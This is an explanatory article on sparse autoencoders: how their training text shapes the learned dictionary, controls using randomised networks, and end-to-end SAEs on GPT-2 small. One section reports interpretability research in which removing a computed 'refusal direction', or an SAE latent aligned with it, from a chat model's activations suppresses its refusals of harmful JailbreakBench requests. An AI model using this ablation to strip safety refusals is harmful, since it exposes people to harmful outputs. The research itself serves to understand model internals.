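# Tying Dictionary Features to a Model's Computation: End-to-End Sparse Autoencoders and Parameter Decomposition

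## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and where its training text comes in

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It takes a vector that a language model produces partway through its computation and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction represents something recognisable, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence, and that the model uses these same directions in its computation. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs.

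An SAE is trained to rewrite the internal states that a larger model produces when it processes text, and whoever trains the SAE chooses that text. A different choice can give a different set of directions for the same model, which is awkward because the directions are supposed to describe the model.

### Activations, weights and superposition

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. At each position, it carries a vector called the residual stream from the first layer to the last. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this work.

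Every layer has two blocks, and each block reads the residual stream and adds its result back in. The attention block moves information between positions. Its query and key matrices determine how strongly a position draws on each earlier one, and its value and output matrices determine what information is moved. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. One matrix maps the position's vector to a longer list of numbers, the neurons. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each neuron (the ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero), and another matrix maps the result back to a vector of the original length.

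The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, which stay the same for every input. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, and it exists only for a particular piece of text. Because an SAE decomposes activations, it also depends on text.

Neurons are hard to interpret one by one because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little.

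In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, but rare features seldom occur together, so the interference is tolerable. High-dimensional spaces have far more room for this than a plane does, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The SAE approach assumes that much of this carries over to real networks, but the demonstration covers only small networks on synthetic data,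 and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to undo superposition. In the notation of Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, slightly simplified, it has two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = D^{\top} z + b_d$$

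Here $a$ is the activation. The encoder, on the left, turns it into a much longer list $z$ of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each row of $D$ by its number in $z$, then adds up the results and a fixed offset $b_d$ to get the reconstruction $\hat a$. The rows of $D$ are the learned directions, and together they make up the dictionary. A latent (many papers say "feature") is one row along with its number $z_j$ on a given input. For GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues used 46,080 latents for a residual stream of 768 dimensions, sixty times as many.

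Training adjusts $W_e$, $D$ and the two offsets to make the following number small:

$$L_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\;\lVert a_i - \hat a_i\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \phi\,\lVert z_i\rVert_1\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the latent amounts multiplied by a constant $\phi$, so every active latent adds to the loss. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without this penalty an SAE could reproduce its inputs without separating anything. A larger $\phi$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The rows of $D$ must also have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking $z$ and scaling up $D$ to match. The loss is local because it compares activations at a single layer.

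The index $i$ runs over the $N$ tokens of the autoencoder's training text, which can be called the dictionary corpus to distinguish it from the text the model itself was trained on. In a typical example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) runs the model over the Pile (a large public collection of text), saves the activations at one layer, and trains the autoencoder on 5 to 50 million of these vectors. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors for a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and found that more data made the latents look sharper. Braun and colleagues used about 410 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each.

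Nothing in the formula refers to what the model does with $\hat a$ afterwards. The later layers and the predicted token play no part.

### Measuring what the reconstruction preserves

To test whether a dictionary keeps what matters for the model's predictions, researchers splice it into the model by replacing $a$ with $\hat a$ and running the rest of the model. They then use two measures to compare the resulting predictions with those of the untouched model.

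Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "roof". After some prompt the original model gives them probabilities $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, and the model with the SAE spliced in gives $q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ is from $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} = 0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.236-0.081-0.069 \approx 0.085$$

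It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Order matters: with $p$ and $q$ exchanged the answer is about 0.092.

Cross-entropy (CE) loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next in the text. If that token is "mat", the loss rises from $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.357$ for the original model to $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$ for the spliced model. The CE loss increase is the average of such differences over an evaluation text. The difference can be negative on a single token. If the text had continued with "roof", the spliced model would have done better than the original by luck. KL divergence compares the spliced model's predictions with the original's, while the CE loss increase compares how well each model predicts a text. The two are equal on average only if the text follows the original model's probabilities.

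A variant of this measure expresses the damage as a share of the damage done by deleting the MLP layer's activations altogether. For the dictionary of 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, that share is 21%, which means the dictionary recovers 79% of what the layer contributes to prediction. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents and a light penalty, recovers 94.5%. They advise treating such percentages with considerable caution because they expect a long tail of features, with each further gain in the percentage requiring more features than the one before.

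These numbers mean little without L0, the average number of latents active per token, because almost any SAE can reconstruct well if it uses thousands of latents at once. The loss penalizes the sum of the latents' activations as a proxy for this count, since the count itself changes in jumps and has no useful gradient for training.

Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it matters for explaining the network's behaviour on the training distribution. They criticise local SAEs because a feature's effect on squared error may be a poor measure of its functional importance.

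### How a corpus shapes a dictionary

The training text affects the dictionary most simply through what it covers. The loss is a sum over the tokens of the corpus, so something that never occurs there adds nothing to the loss and gets no latent. For instance, a chat model's refusals of harmful requests are rare on ordinary web pages, so a dictionary trained on web text can miss the direction behind those refusals.

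The misfit can also be subtler than a missing latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimum of this kind of loss must meet. One is that no latent should fire only when some other latent is already firing. A dictionary with separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" incurs a sparsity penalty for both on every labrador. The loss is lower with one latent for labradors and one for all other dogs, so training pushes the dictionary towards that split. Dorrell checked a public GPT-2 small SAE trained on OpenWebText. None of about 14 million pairs of latents broke the rule on OpenWebText or English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent that responds to islands and beaches in web text fires inside nested indentation in code, and only where a broader whitespace latent is already active. An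 SAE trained on code would presumably have divided up whitespace differently. Breaking the rule is good evidence that a dictionary was fitted to other text. Meeting it proves little, because the conditions are necessary rather than sufficient and hold for an idealised dictionary without the encoder's constraints.

Weighting matters even for things that do occur. Suppose a feature appears in a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with length $s$, and overlaps with no other. A latent of amount $z$ along it costs $(s-z)^2+\phi z$ on each of those tokens, which is smallest at $z = s-\phi/2$. Compared with having no such latent, the average loss falls by

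$$p\,\Big(s-\frac{\phi}{2}\Big)^2$$

as long as $s$ exceeds $\phi/2$. With a limited number of latents, training therefore favours what is frequent and what is large. A feature that appears once in ten thousand tokens is worth a hundredth as much as an equally large one that appears once in a hundred, even if the rare one decides the model's answer and the common one changes nothing. Real features overlap, so this is only a sketch, but the pattern shows up in practice: in one of the larger dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, more than a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

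An SAE may not learn a separate latent for a concept that is rare in its training data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an SAE for an image model formed none for purple underparts, which appear in very few of the bird photographs in its data. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) treats the poor representation of rare concepts as a general limitation of standard SAEs, and trains specialised ones to address it. But a small share of a large dataset can still contain many examples. Arabic script makes up just 0.13% of the training tokens in *Towards Monosemanticity*, yet a clear latent for it emerged. At that rate, 8 billion tokens would include around 10 million in Arabic script.

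A bigger dictionary helps only partly, because the extra latents capture rarer features but also split common ones into ever finer cases. Dorrell points out that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, one latent per data point is an optimal solution, at which point the dictionary is a copy of the corpus.

The third influence, data structure, is the hardest to detect. A latent may describe a regularity in the text that the model does not use. An SAE trained on a network whose weights have been scrambled, erasing what it had learned, still yields latents for single words such as "file" and "nature". Bricken and colleagues ran this control and found the result reassuring, because they could interpret little beyond those single-word latents, while they could interpret many latents from the trained model.

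Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on larger models, from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They had a language model write an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE and tested how well the explanation identified the tokens on which the latent fires. The trained network scored clearly higher than the randomised ones in the smallest models, but the curves overlapped in the largest. A control in which every token received fresh random noise scored near chance, so the test does detect some structure, which seems to be largely that of language passing through an untrained network. The trained and random networks did differ in how narrow their latents were. On random networks the latents fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, while on trained networks they became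 less tied to single tokens in later layers. A high average score therefore does not prove that an SAE has found learned computation, though the result does not show that the latents of trained models are artefacts.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the training text, no reconstruction loss can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions. The model may well treat them separately on other text.

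Researchers can test individual latents after training. When Bricken and colleagues switched off their Arabic latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. Because the SAE's training did not use those effects, the result is evidence that the model uses the direction. But such tests can only evaluate the latents that training produced, so they cannot recover any that it missed.

### Changing the loss or decomposing the weights

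In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried to choose the training text more carefully by sampling it from the model itself, with only a start-of-text marker as the prompt. They then trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initialization and measured the share of latents the two had in common. For Pythia 2.8B, an open model without instruction training, the share was 29% with the model's own text and 13% with FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. But web text from the Pile gave more stable latents than self-generated text in all five models used for that comparison. Agreement between two SAEs is also only weak evidence that the model uses the latents they share.

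Two other proposals change the training objective. Braun and colleagues train the SAE end to end, replacing the squared error with the KL divergence between the model's output with and without the reconstruction, so a latent lowers the loss only by helping to preserve the model's predictions. The other proposal decomposes the model's weights, which are the same for every input, into parts that add up to the original matrices. Both methods still run the model over text, the end-to-end SAE to compare outputs and the weight decomposition to find out which parts each input needs. This raises the questions of how much the result still depends on the choice of text and what drawbacks come with the improvement.

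## A refusal direction that dictionaries trained on web text miss

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open model from Alibaba, much of this behaviour depends on a single direction in the residual stream, and removing that direction makes the model comply with many requests it would otherwise refuse. The direction is a good test for a dictionary because researchers can compute it without an SAE, whereas they usually don't know in advance which directions a dictionary should contain.

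To find the direction, they run the model on pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, record the activation at the last token of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \overline{a}_{\text{harm}} - \overline{a}_{\text{safe}}$$

### Two dictionaries for one chat model

In November 2024, four interpretability researchers computed $r$ from 64 such pairs and used it to compare two SAEs for this model. Both SAEs read the residual stream at layer 13 of 24, had 32,768 latents, and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same hyperparameters. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations between people and various chat models. The team put the Pile passages into Qwen's chat format as well, so that formatting alone could not explain a difference between the SAEs.

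On standard measures, each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Dictionary corpus | Evaluation text | L0 | CE loss increase | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LmSys | LmSys | 57 | 0.390 | 81.16% |
| Pile | LmSys | 75 | 0.502 | 75.42% |
| LmSys | Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 74.15% |
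| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 80.81% |

From these averages, the Pile SAE looks like a somewhat worse dictionary for chat. On refusal the gap was much wider.

The team passed the harmful and harmless activations through each SAE and took the difference of the average reconstructions. The decoder's offset cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

$$\hat r = D^{\top}\mu, \qquad \mu = \overline{z}_{\text{harm}} - \overline{z}_{\text{safe}}$$

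Each entry of $\mu$ is how much more one latent fires on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The chat-trained SAE's $\hat r$ was closer to $r$ in angle and in relative squared error, $\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2/\lVert r\rVert^2$.

A dictionary can reconstruct a direction well and still be of little use if it needs hundreds of latents to do so. The team therefore kept only the $k$ latents with the largest entries in $\mu$, refitted their coefficients to best match $r$, and measured how the error fell as $k$ grew. With one latent, the best coefficient leaves a relative error of $1-\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the latent and $r$, so a latent with a cosine of 0.5 would miss three quarters of the squared length of $r$. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to match $r$ better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

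The top latents were also easier to interpret in the chat SAE. The largest, with a coefficient of 1.55, fires on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before the refusal. The second (0.92) fires in similar places, often on requests for sexual content, and the third (−0.79) fires at the end of harmless instructions. In the Pile SAE, the largest (1.18) also fires on formatting tokens, but often at the end of a reply. The second (0.99) fires on newlines, often in text about chemistry. The third (−0.84) fires at the end of harmless instructions and is the only one of the three with an obvious connection to refusal. These interpretations come from a quick look at the passages on which each latent fires most strongly.

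The steering test asked whether the latents affect behaviour. From each SAE the team took the latent best aligned with $r$ and removed its direction $\hat d$ from every activation $c$, at every layer and token position:

$$c' = c - (c\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

On 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a standard set of such requests, removing the chat SAE's latent suppressed more refusals than removing the Pile SAE's latent, and slightly more than removing $r$ itself. The Pile latent seems to represent something broader, since it often fires on words like "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appear. The team scored only whether the model refused. They read some answers to check that the model still worked, but did not measure its general abilities after the intervention.

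They also trained two SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen without chat training. The base-model SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. So for this direction, the choice of training text mattered more than whether the activations came from the model that refuses.

This was an interim result on one small model, with one standard ReLU SAE per combination of model and corpus. The team's explanation was that harmful text in general is common enough on the web for an SAE to learn a latent for it, but harmful instructions addressed to an assistant are too rare, which is the frequency effect described earlier.

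Later work makes that explanation more plausible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. The most frequent directions appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four SAE designs, each with the correct number of latents and the correct L0, all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%, so uneven frequencies account for its loss. The other three recovered almost none even with equal frequencies (one found 3 of the 3,200), so rarity cannot be the only reason an SAE misses a direction.

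### Choosing a better corpus

If web text lacks refusals, an SAE can be trained on text that has them, and this works well when the target is known. Even an SAE trained only on the user instructions from LmSys, about 100 million tokens, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE did. Anthropic researchers had similarly reported in 2024 that adding synthetic text about bioweapons to an SAE's training mix produced more latents on that subject.

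However, the chat SAE did worse than the Pile SAE on Pile text, where it used more latents per token and explained less of the variance. The team also guesses that a very narrow corpus could cause a further problem, because a wide dictionary with few concepts to learn might use its spare latents for ever finer combinations of them.

The more serious limit is that someone has to know what training data to include. The team knew to try chat data because they already had the refusal direction and could see that the Pile SAE handled it badly. An auditor looking for an unnoticed behaviour has no such direction to check against and cannot know which text would bring the behaviour out. The team had hoped that one SAE per model would serve for any later question, but after this experiment they thought that much less likely. They suggested training very wide SAEs on diverse data, or finding efficient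 ways to adapt an existing SAE to a new domain.

### Text that the model writes itself

The replies in LmSys come from many different models, and the team suspected that replies written by Qwen might have worked better. Cho and colleagues had the model write the entire corpus, hoping to avoid having to choose a text dataset. They argue that training an SAE on text unlike the model's own training data leads it to learn "fake features", latents that misrepresent the model's activations.

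To count fake latents, the researchers fed the model random token sequences. A latent counts as fake if it is active on more than 10% of this input, and the fake feature ratio is the share of the dictionary that is fake. In five of the seven models tested, the ratio was lower for dictionaries trained on the model's own generated text than for those trained on either of two web corpora, the Pile and FineWeb. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, which were themselves trained on the Pile.

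The ratios are small fractions of a percent, so counts are easier to judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 68 of 16,384 latents were fake with self-generated text, compared with about 88 with the Pile and 90 with FineWeb. For GPT-2 small, the average over two training runs was 14 of 12,288 with self-generated text and 14.5 with the Pile, almost no difference. For Pythia 2.8B, self-generated text gave about 72, a few more than either web corpus.

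It is also doubtful that the ratio measures what its name suggests. A latent that is active on a tenth of random tokens is very general, and the model may well use it, for instance to track position. Conversely, a latent for a regularity of English prose that the model does not use would probably be inactive on random tokens and be counted as genuine. Cho and colleagues did not inspect the fake latents individually or test the effect of removing them.

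They also trained simple classifiers on the reconstructed activations to predict the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of Yelp reviews and whether sentences were grammatical. Self-generated text gave the best accuracy in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task, including all six on grammaticality. Many of the margins are tiny, and one of the twelve wins is by only 0.01 percentage points over the Pile. On film reviews, Gemma 2B did clearly worse with its own text (77.3%) than with FineWeb (83.9%). Another test spliced the SAEs into the model and measured how well its predictions were preserved on several kinds of text. The SAEs trained on self-generated text were more consistent across these than those trained on FineWeb, and about as consistent as those trained on the Pile.

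None of this settles the refusal problem. Cho and colleagues tested no instruction-tuned models, so there were no trained refusals to find. Whatever a model seldom writes unprompted will also be rare in a corpus sampled from it. Because every passage began with the same start-of-text marker, the openings varied little, and less than half a percent of Gemma 2B's vocabulary ever appeared as the first token. The researcher's choice of sampling method still shapes the corpus, and a behaviour that only an unusual prompt triggers could easily be missing.

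### Selecting latents with one kind of question

The choice of text also matters after training, when a researcher uses text to pick out the latent that seems to represent a concept. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied this for answerability, which is whether a question can be answered from the information supplied. They used existing SAEs for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, with about 131,000 latents each. Using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, they searched for single latents whose activation at the last token separates answerable from unanswerable questions. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the whole activation.

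On SQuAD, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. The probes have far more parameters, so their lead is unsurprising. Both were then tested on four other kinds of question without retraining. At layer 31, several latents and the probe did well on equations with missing variables. A few latents matched the probe on another set of passage questions, and a few recognised whether a question concerned a real celebrity, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on yes/no questions. A latent's SQuAD score did not reliably predict how it would do on the other questions. Combining several latents improved the SQuAD score but did not beat the best single latent on the other questions.

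The dictionary was often adequate. At layer 20, it had good latents for the yes/no, equation and celebrity questions, but the search on SQuAD had selected different ones. Heindrich and colleagues therefore attribute much of the failure to the search procedure. They did not vary the SAE's training text, so the study does not show whether a different corpus would have yielded one latent for answerability in general. The results do imply that a latent's label, like the dictionary, can depend on the choice of text. Probes also transferred unevenly, so the difficulty is not unique to SAEs.

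### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A better corpus helps only if the latents describe the model, and an SAE also produces latents for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this with three kinds of random network. The first was a trained Pythia model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The second kept the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and randomised the rest. The third was the Pythia model before its first training step. They trained every SAE on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, a public web-based corpus. Each SAE had 64 latents per dimension, with a total of 32 latents active on each token.

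In the largest models, the scores for how well a written explanation fits a latent overlapped between trained and random networks. On several measures, networks whose noise matched the scale of the trained weights resembled the trained network more closely than the untrained starting point did, so these measures may partly reflect the size of the weights.

One possible reason for the overlap is that the structure is already there in the input. Suppose the vectors $x$ entering a network are sparse combinations of directions, $x = Fz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. A layer that multiplies by any matrix $W$, random or not, gives

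$$Wx = (WF)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

This is also a sparse combination, with the same $z$ and new directions $WF$, so an SAE can look for the same sparse causes. In toy experiments, small random networks with a nonlinearity seemed to make their inputs sparser, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects explains the results on language models.

A random network still computes something, even if it only passes on the structure of its input, and an SAE may describe that correctly. The latents would then be real features of the activations, and the mistake would be attributing them to training. This is one of several replies to the view that an SAE's latents are no guide to what a model has learned.

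The overlap may also be specific to language, where many meaningful concepts correspond to particular words, which makes them rare. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or visible in any single move.

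Another reply is that averaging over 100 latents hides how much narrower the latents of random networks are. Heap and colleagues measured this narrowness with the entropy $-\sum_t q_t \ln q_t$, where $q_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires only on "file" scores 0, and one that fires equally on four different tokens scores $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. But the entropy was also high throughout in the control that gave every token fresh noise, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract.

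In a related check, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomised part of the SAE. One version had fixed random decoder directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Across the main comparisons, these constrained SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on classifying concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits of the model's knowledge. This result casts more doubt on the scores than on the SAEs. The constrained SAEs still learned something, since the first two versions each trained the other half of the SAE, and a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees.

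### Structure in the data and structure in the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Chughtai and Bushnaq give a general reason to expect this kind of problem. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns at a layer, from features of the model, which its computation uses. Their argument applies to any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation, including the standard SAE.

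The argument's first premise is that activations are transformed inputs, so they can carry patterns from the data whether or not the model uses those patterns. Suppose a model takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, which always lie on a complicated curve in the available data, and treats them as unrelated. Anyone studying its activations would find the curve and might think it important. The second premise is that real text reflects countless regularities of the world, and a finite model can use only some of them. Both premises are hard to dispute, and the results on random networks fit them well.

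The third premise is that a single layer's activations do not show which patterns the model uses or how it divides them up. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with four latents can have one for each combination, with one active at a time, or one each for blue, red, square and circle, with two active at a time. A sparsity penalty favours the combined latents even though the model uses colour and shape separately. Sparsity does not always favour combinations. For example, if three colours and three shapes were active at once, six separate latents would be active, compared with nine combined ones. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept this, but reply that the sparser description still need not be the one the model uses.

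The last premise is that some of what the model uses does not stand out in the activations. Suppose a layer of ten neurons together approximates $x^2$, and the result is read out as $w\cdot a$. The output depends only on the component of $a$ along $w$, so changes in the nine perpendicular directions have no effect. But the activations vary in several directions as $x$ changes, and nothing makes an SAE pick out $w$. In a larger layer that computes thousands of such functions in overlapping sets of neurons, the directions that don't affect the output could even look interpretable, because each would fire on inputs related to its function. The gradient of the output with respect to $a$ is exactly $w$, however, so a method that uses downstream effects finds the direction immediately.

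Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that a decomposition method needs information about how the model uses its activations before it can identify features. They have a related worry that SAEs depend on their training text, since the model presumably has one set of features whatever text is used to study it. This second argument is weaker, because two corpora might bring out different parts of the same set. The refusal experiment is compatible with either view.

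Several commenters on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* thought the title too strong for an argument built from constructed examples. The reply conceded that the argument was not conclusive, hence the "may". Others pointed out that researchers can test a latent by changing it and watching the output, as the refusal team did. The reply was that such a test can show that a direction has an effect, but cannot distinguish the model's own feature from a direction that is only close to it.

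A more basic disagreement was about what a decomposition is for. One commenter argued that knowing a model represents "red square" is valuable even if the model handles red and square separately, because people can understand the concept. The reply was that the individual neurons also contain all the information but divide it badly, and that finding the right division is the whole task. Which side is right depends on the purpose. A monitor that must flag harmful requests may need only a latent that fires at the right times, while an explanation of how the model reaches a refusal needs the parts the model uses.

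Another commenter questioned the turn to weights, arguing that people can't tell from the weights of a classifier that separates A from B whether it is safe unless they know what A and B are, which has to be learned from the data. On this view, any method whose results people are meant to understand must depend partly on text.

One commenter accepted the point about unused patterns in the data but thought that accounting for each feature's effect on the output would largely solve the problem, and named end-to-end SAEs as a promising attempt. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the commenter had conceded their main claim, and doubted that any current method handles all of their examples. They also agreed with a reader that including a second layer is not enough by itself. If a layer only rotates its input, a curve in the data comes out as a rotated curve, and a dictionary trained to predict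 the layer's output from its input can still divide the curve into segments that the model never uses.

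## Sparse autoencoders trained on the output of GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presented end-to-end SAEs at NeurIPS 2024. They kept the encoder, dictionary and sparsity penalty of a standard SAE and changed only what the training loss compares. They ran nearly all their experiments on GPT-2 small and a few on a one-million-parameter model that writes simple stories.

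### Three losses for the same autoencoder

Let $a^{(k)}$ be the residual stream at layer $k$ of the untouched model, and let $y$ be the model's distribution over the next token. An SAE at layer $l$ replaces $a^{(l)}$ with a reconstruction $\hat a^{(l)}$, and the later layers then produce $\hat a^{(k)}$ and $\hat y$ instead. With $z$ for the latents, the three losses for one token are:

$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a^{(l)}-\hat a^{(l)}\rVert_2^2 + \phi\lVert z\rVert_1$$

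$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\lVert z\rVert_1$$

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\lVert z\rVert_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\rVert_2^2$$

The first two are the local and end-to-end losses described earlier. The third, which can be called the downstream loss, also compares the activations at every layer after the SAE. It does not compare activations at layer $l$ itself, so the SAE can discard information that later layers do not use. The constant $\beta_l$ sets the weight of this term, and $L$ is the number of layers.

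Braun and colleagues did little tuning of the downstream loss. They chose the SAE design and training settings to suit the local loss and reused them for the other two losses, which makes the comparison fairer to the baseline.

### One training step

An SAE at layer 6 (counting from zero), for example, reads the residual stream halfway through GPT-2 small's twelve layers. Each training step uses 16 passages of 1,024 tokens. GPT-2 processes them normally, and the training program stores the layer-6 activations and the predictions $y$ at every position (plus the later activations, if the downstream loss needs them). The SAE then encodes and decodes each layer-6 activation, and the remaining six layers run on the reconstructions to produce $\hat y$. Because of attention, a reconstruction error at one token can also change the predictions at later tokens.

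The program now works backwards from the loss. In the earlier example with "mat", "sofa" and "roof", the original model's probabilities were $p=(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the spliced model's were $q=(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The model computes probabilities from scores called logits, one per token. The derivative of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ with respect to the spliced model's logits is $q-p=(-0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$, so the loss falls if the logit for "mat" rises and the other two drop. Backpropagation carries this vector through the six layers to the reconstruction, where it becomes

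$$g = J^{\top}(q-p)$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the later layers, a matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation. GPT-2's weights help determine $g$ but stay frozen, so the step changes only the SAE. If $d_j$ is row $j$ of the dictionary and latent $j$ is active, the gradients there are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = d_j\cdot g + \phi, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_j} = z_j\, g$$

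The formula on the left shows that making latent $j$ more active lowers the loss only if moving along $d_j$ reduces the KL divergence by more than $\phi$ per unit of length. Training turns $d_j$ towards whatever reduces the divergence, as given by the formula on the right, and the program then rescales $d_j$ to length one.

Local training uses the same two formulas but a different error signal, $g = 2(\hat a - a)$. If a direction has no effect on the later layers' output, the end-to-end $g$ has no component along it, so training doesn't correct the SAE's errors in that direction. A full end-to-end run repeats this step 25,000 times and takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

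### Which errors the output loss counts

For a small reconstruction error $e = \hat a - a$, the KL divergence has a simple approximation that shows what the end-to-end loss favours. The logits change by about $\delta = Je$. The divergence is zero when $e=0$ and never negative, so it has no term proportional to $e$, and its leading term is quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta = \tfrac12\,e^{\top}J^{\top}FJ\,e, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

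Here $F$ is the Fisher matrix of the output, and $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities or this variance. In the three-token example, the logits change by $-0.34$, $0.41$ and $0.69$ (up to a shared constant). Half their weighted variance is 0.076, compared with an exact divergence of 0.085. To second order, the divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first.

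*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the same formula for small changes to an activation. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) adds that $J^{\top}FJ$ is the exact second derivative of the divergence at zero error, even though the network is nonlinear. This holds because the only term containing the network's curvature is multiplied by the slope of the divergence, which is zero at zero error.

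Write $G = J^{\top}FJ$. Averaged over a corpus of $N$ tokens, the two reconstruction terms are

$$\text{local: } \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^{\top} I\, e_i \qquad\qquad \text{end-to-end: } \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tfrac12\, e_i^{\top} G_i\, e_i$$

The identity matrix $I$ treats an error of a given length the same in every direction. The matrix $G_i$ comes from the model and weights each direction by how strongly it affects the prediction in that context. End-to-end training ties the dictionary to the computation in this sense, but it still averages over the corpus, and the researcher still chooses the $N$ tokens.

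In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) describe the same mismatch geometrically. Activations that are close together by ordinary distance can have very different effects on the prediction, and activations that are far apart can have similar effects. They did not compute $G$, because finding $J$ at every activation of a language model takes a lot of computation. End-to-end training avoids this because backpropagation computes only the product $J^{\top}(q-p)$, without constructing all of $J$.

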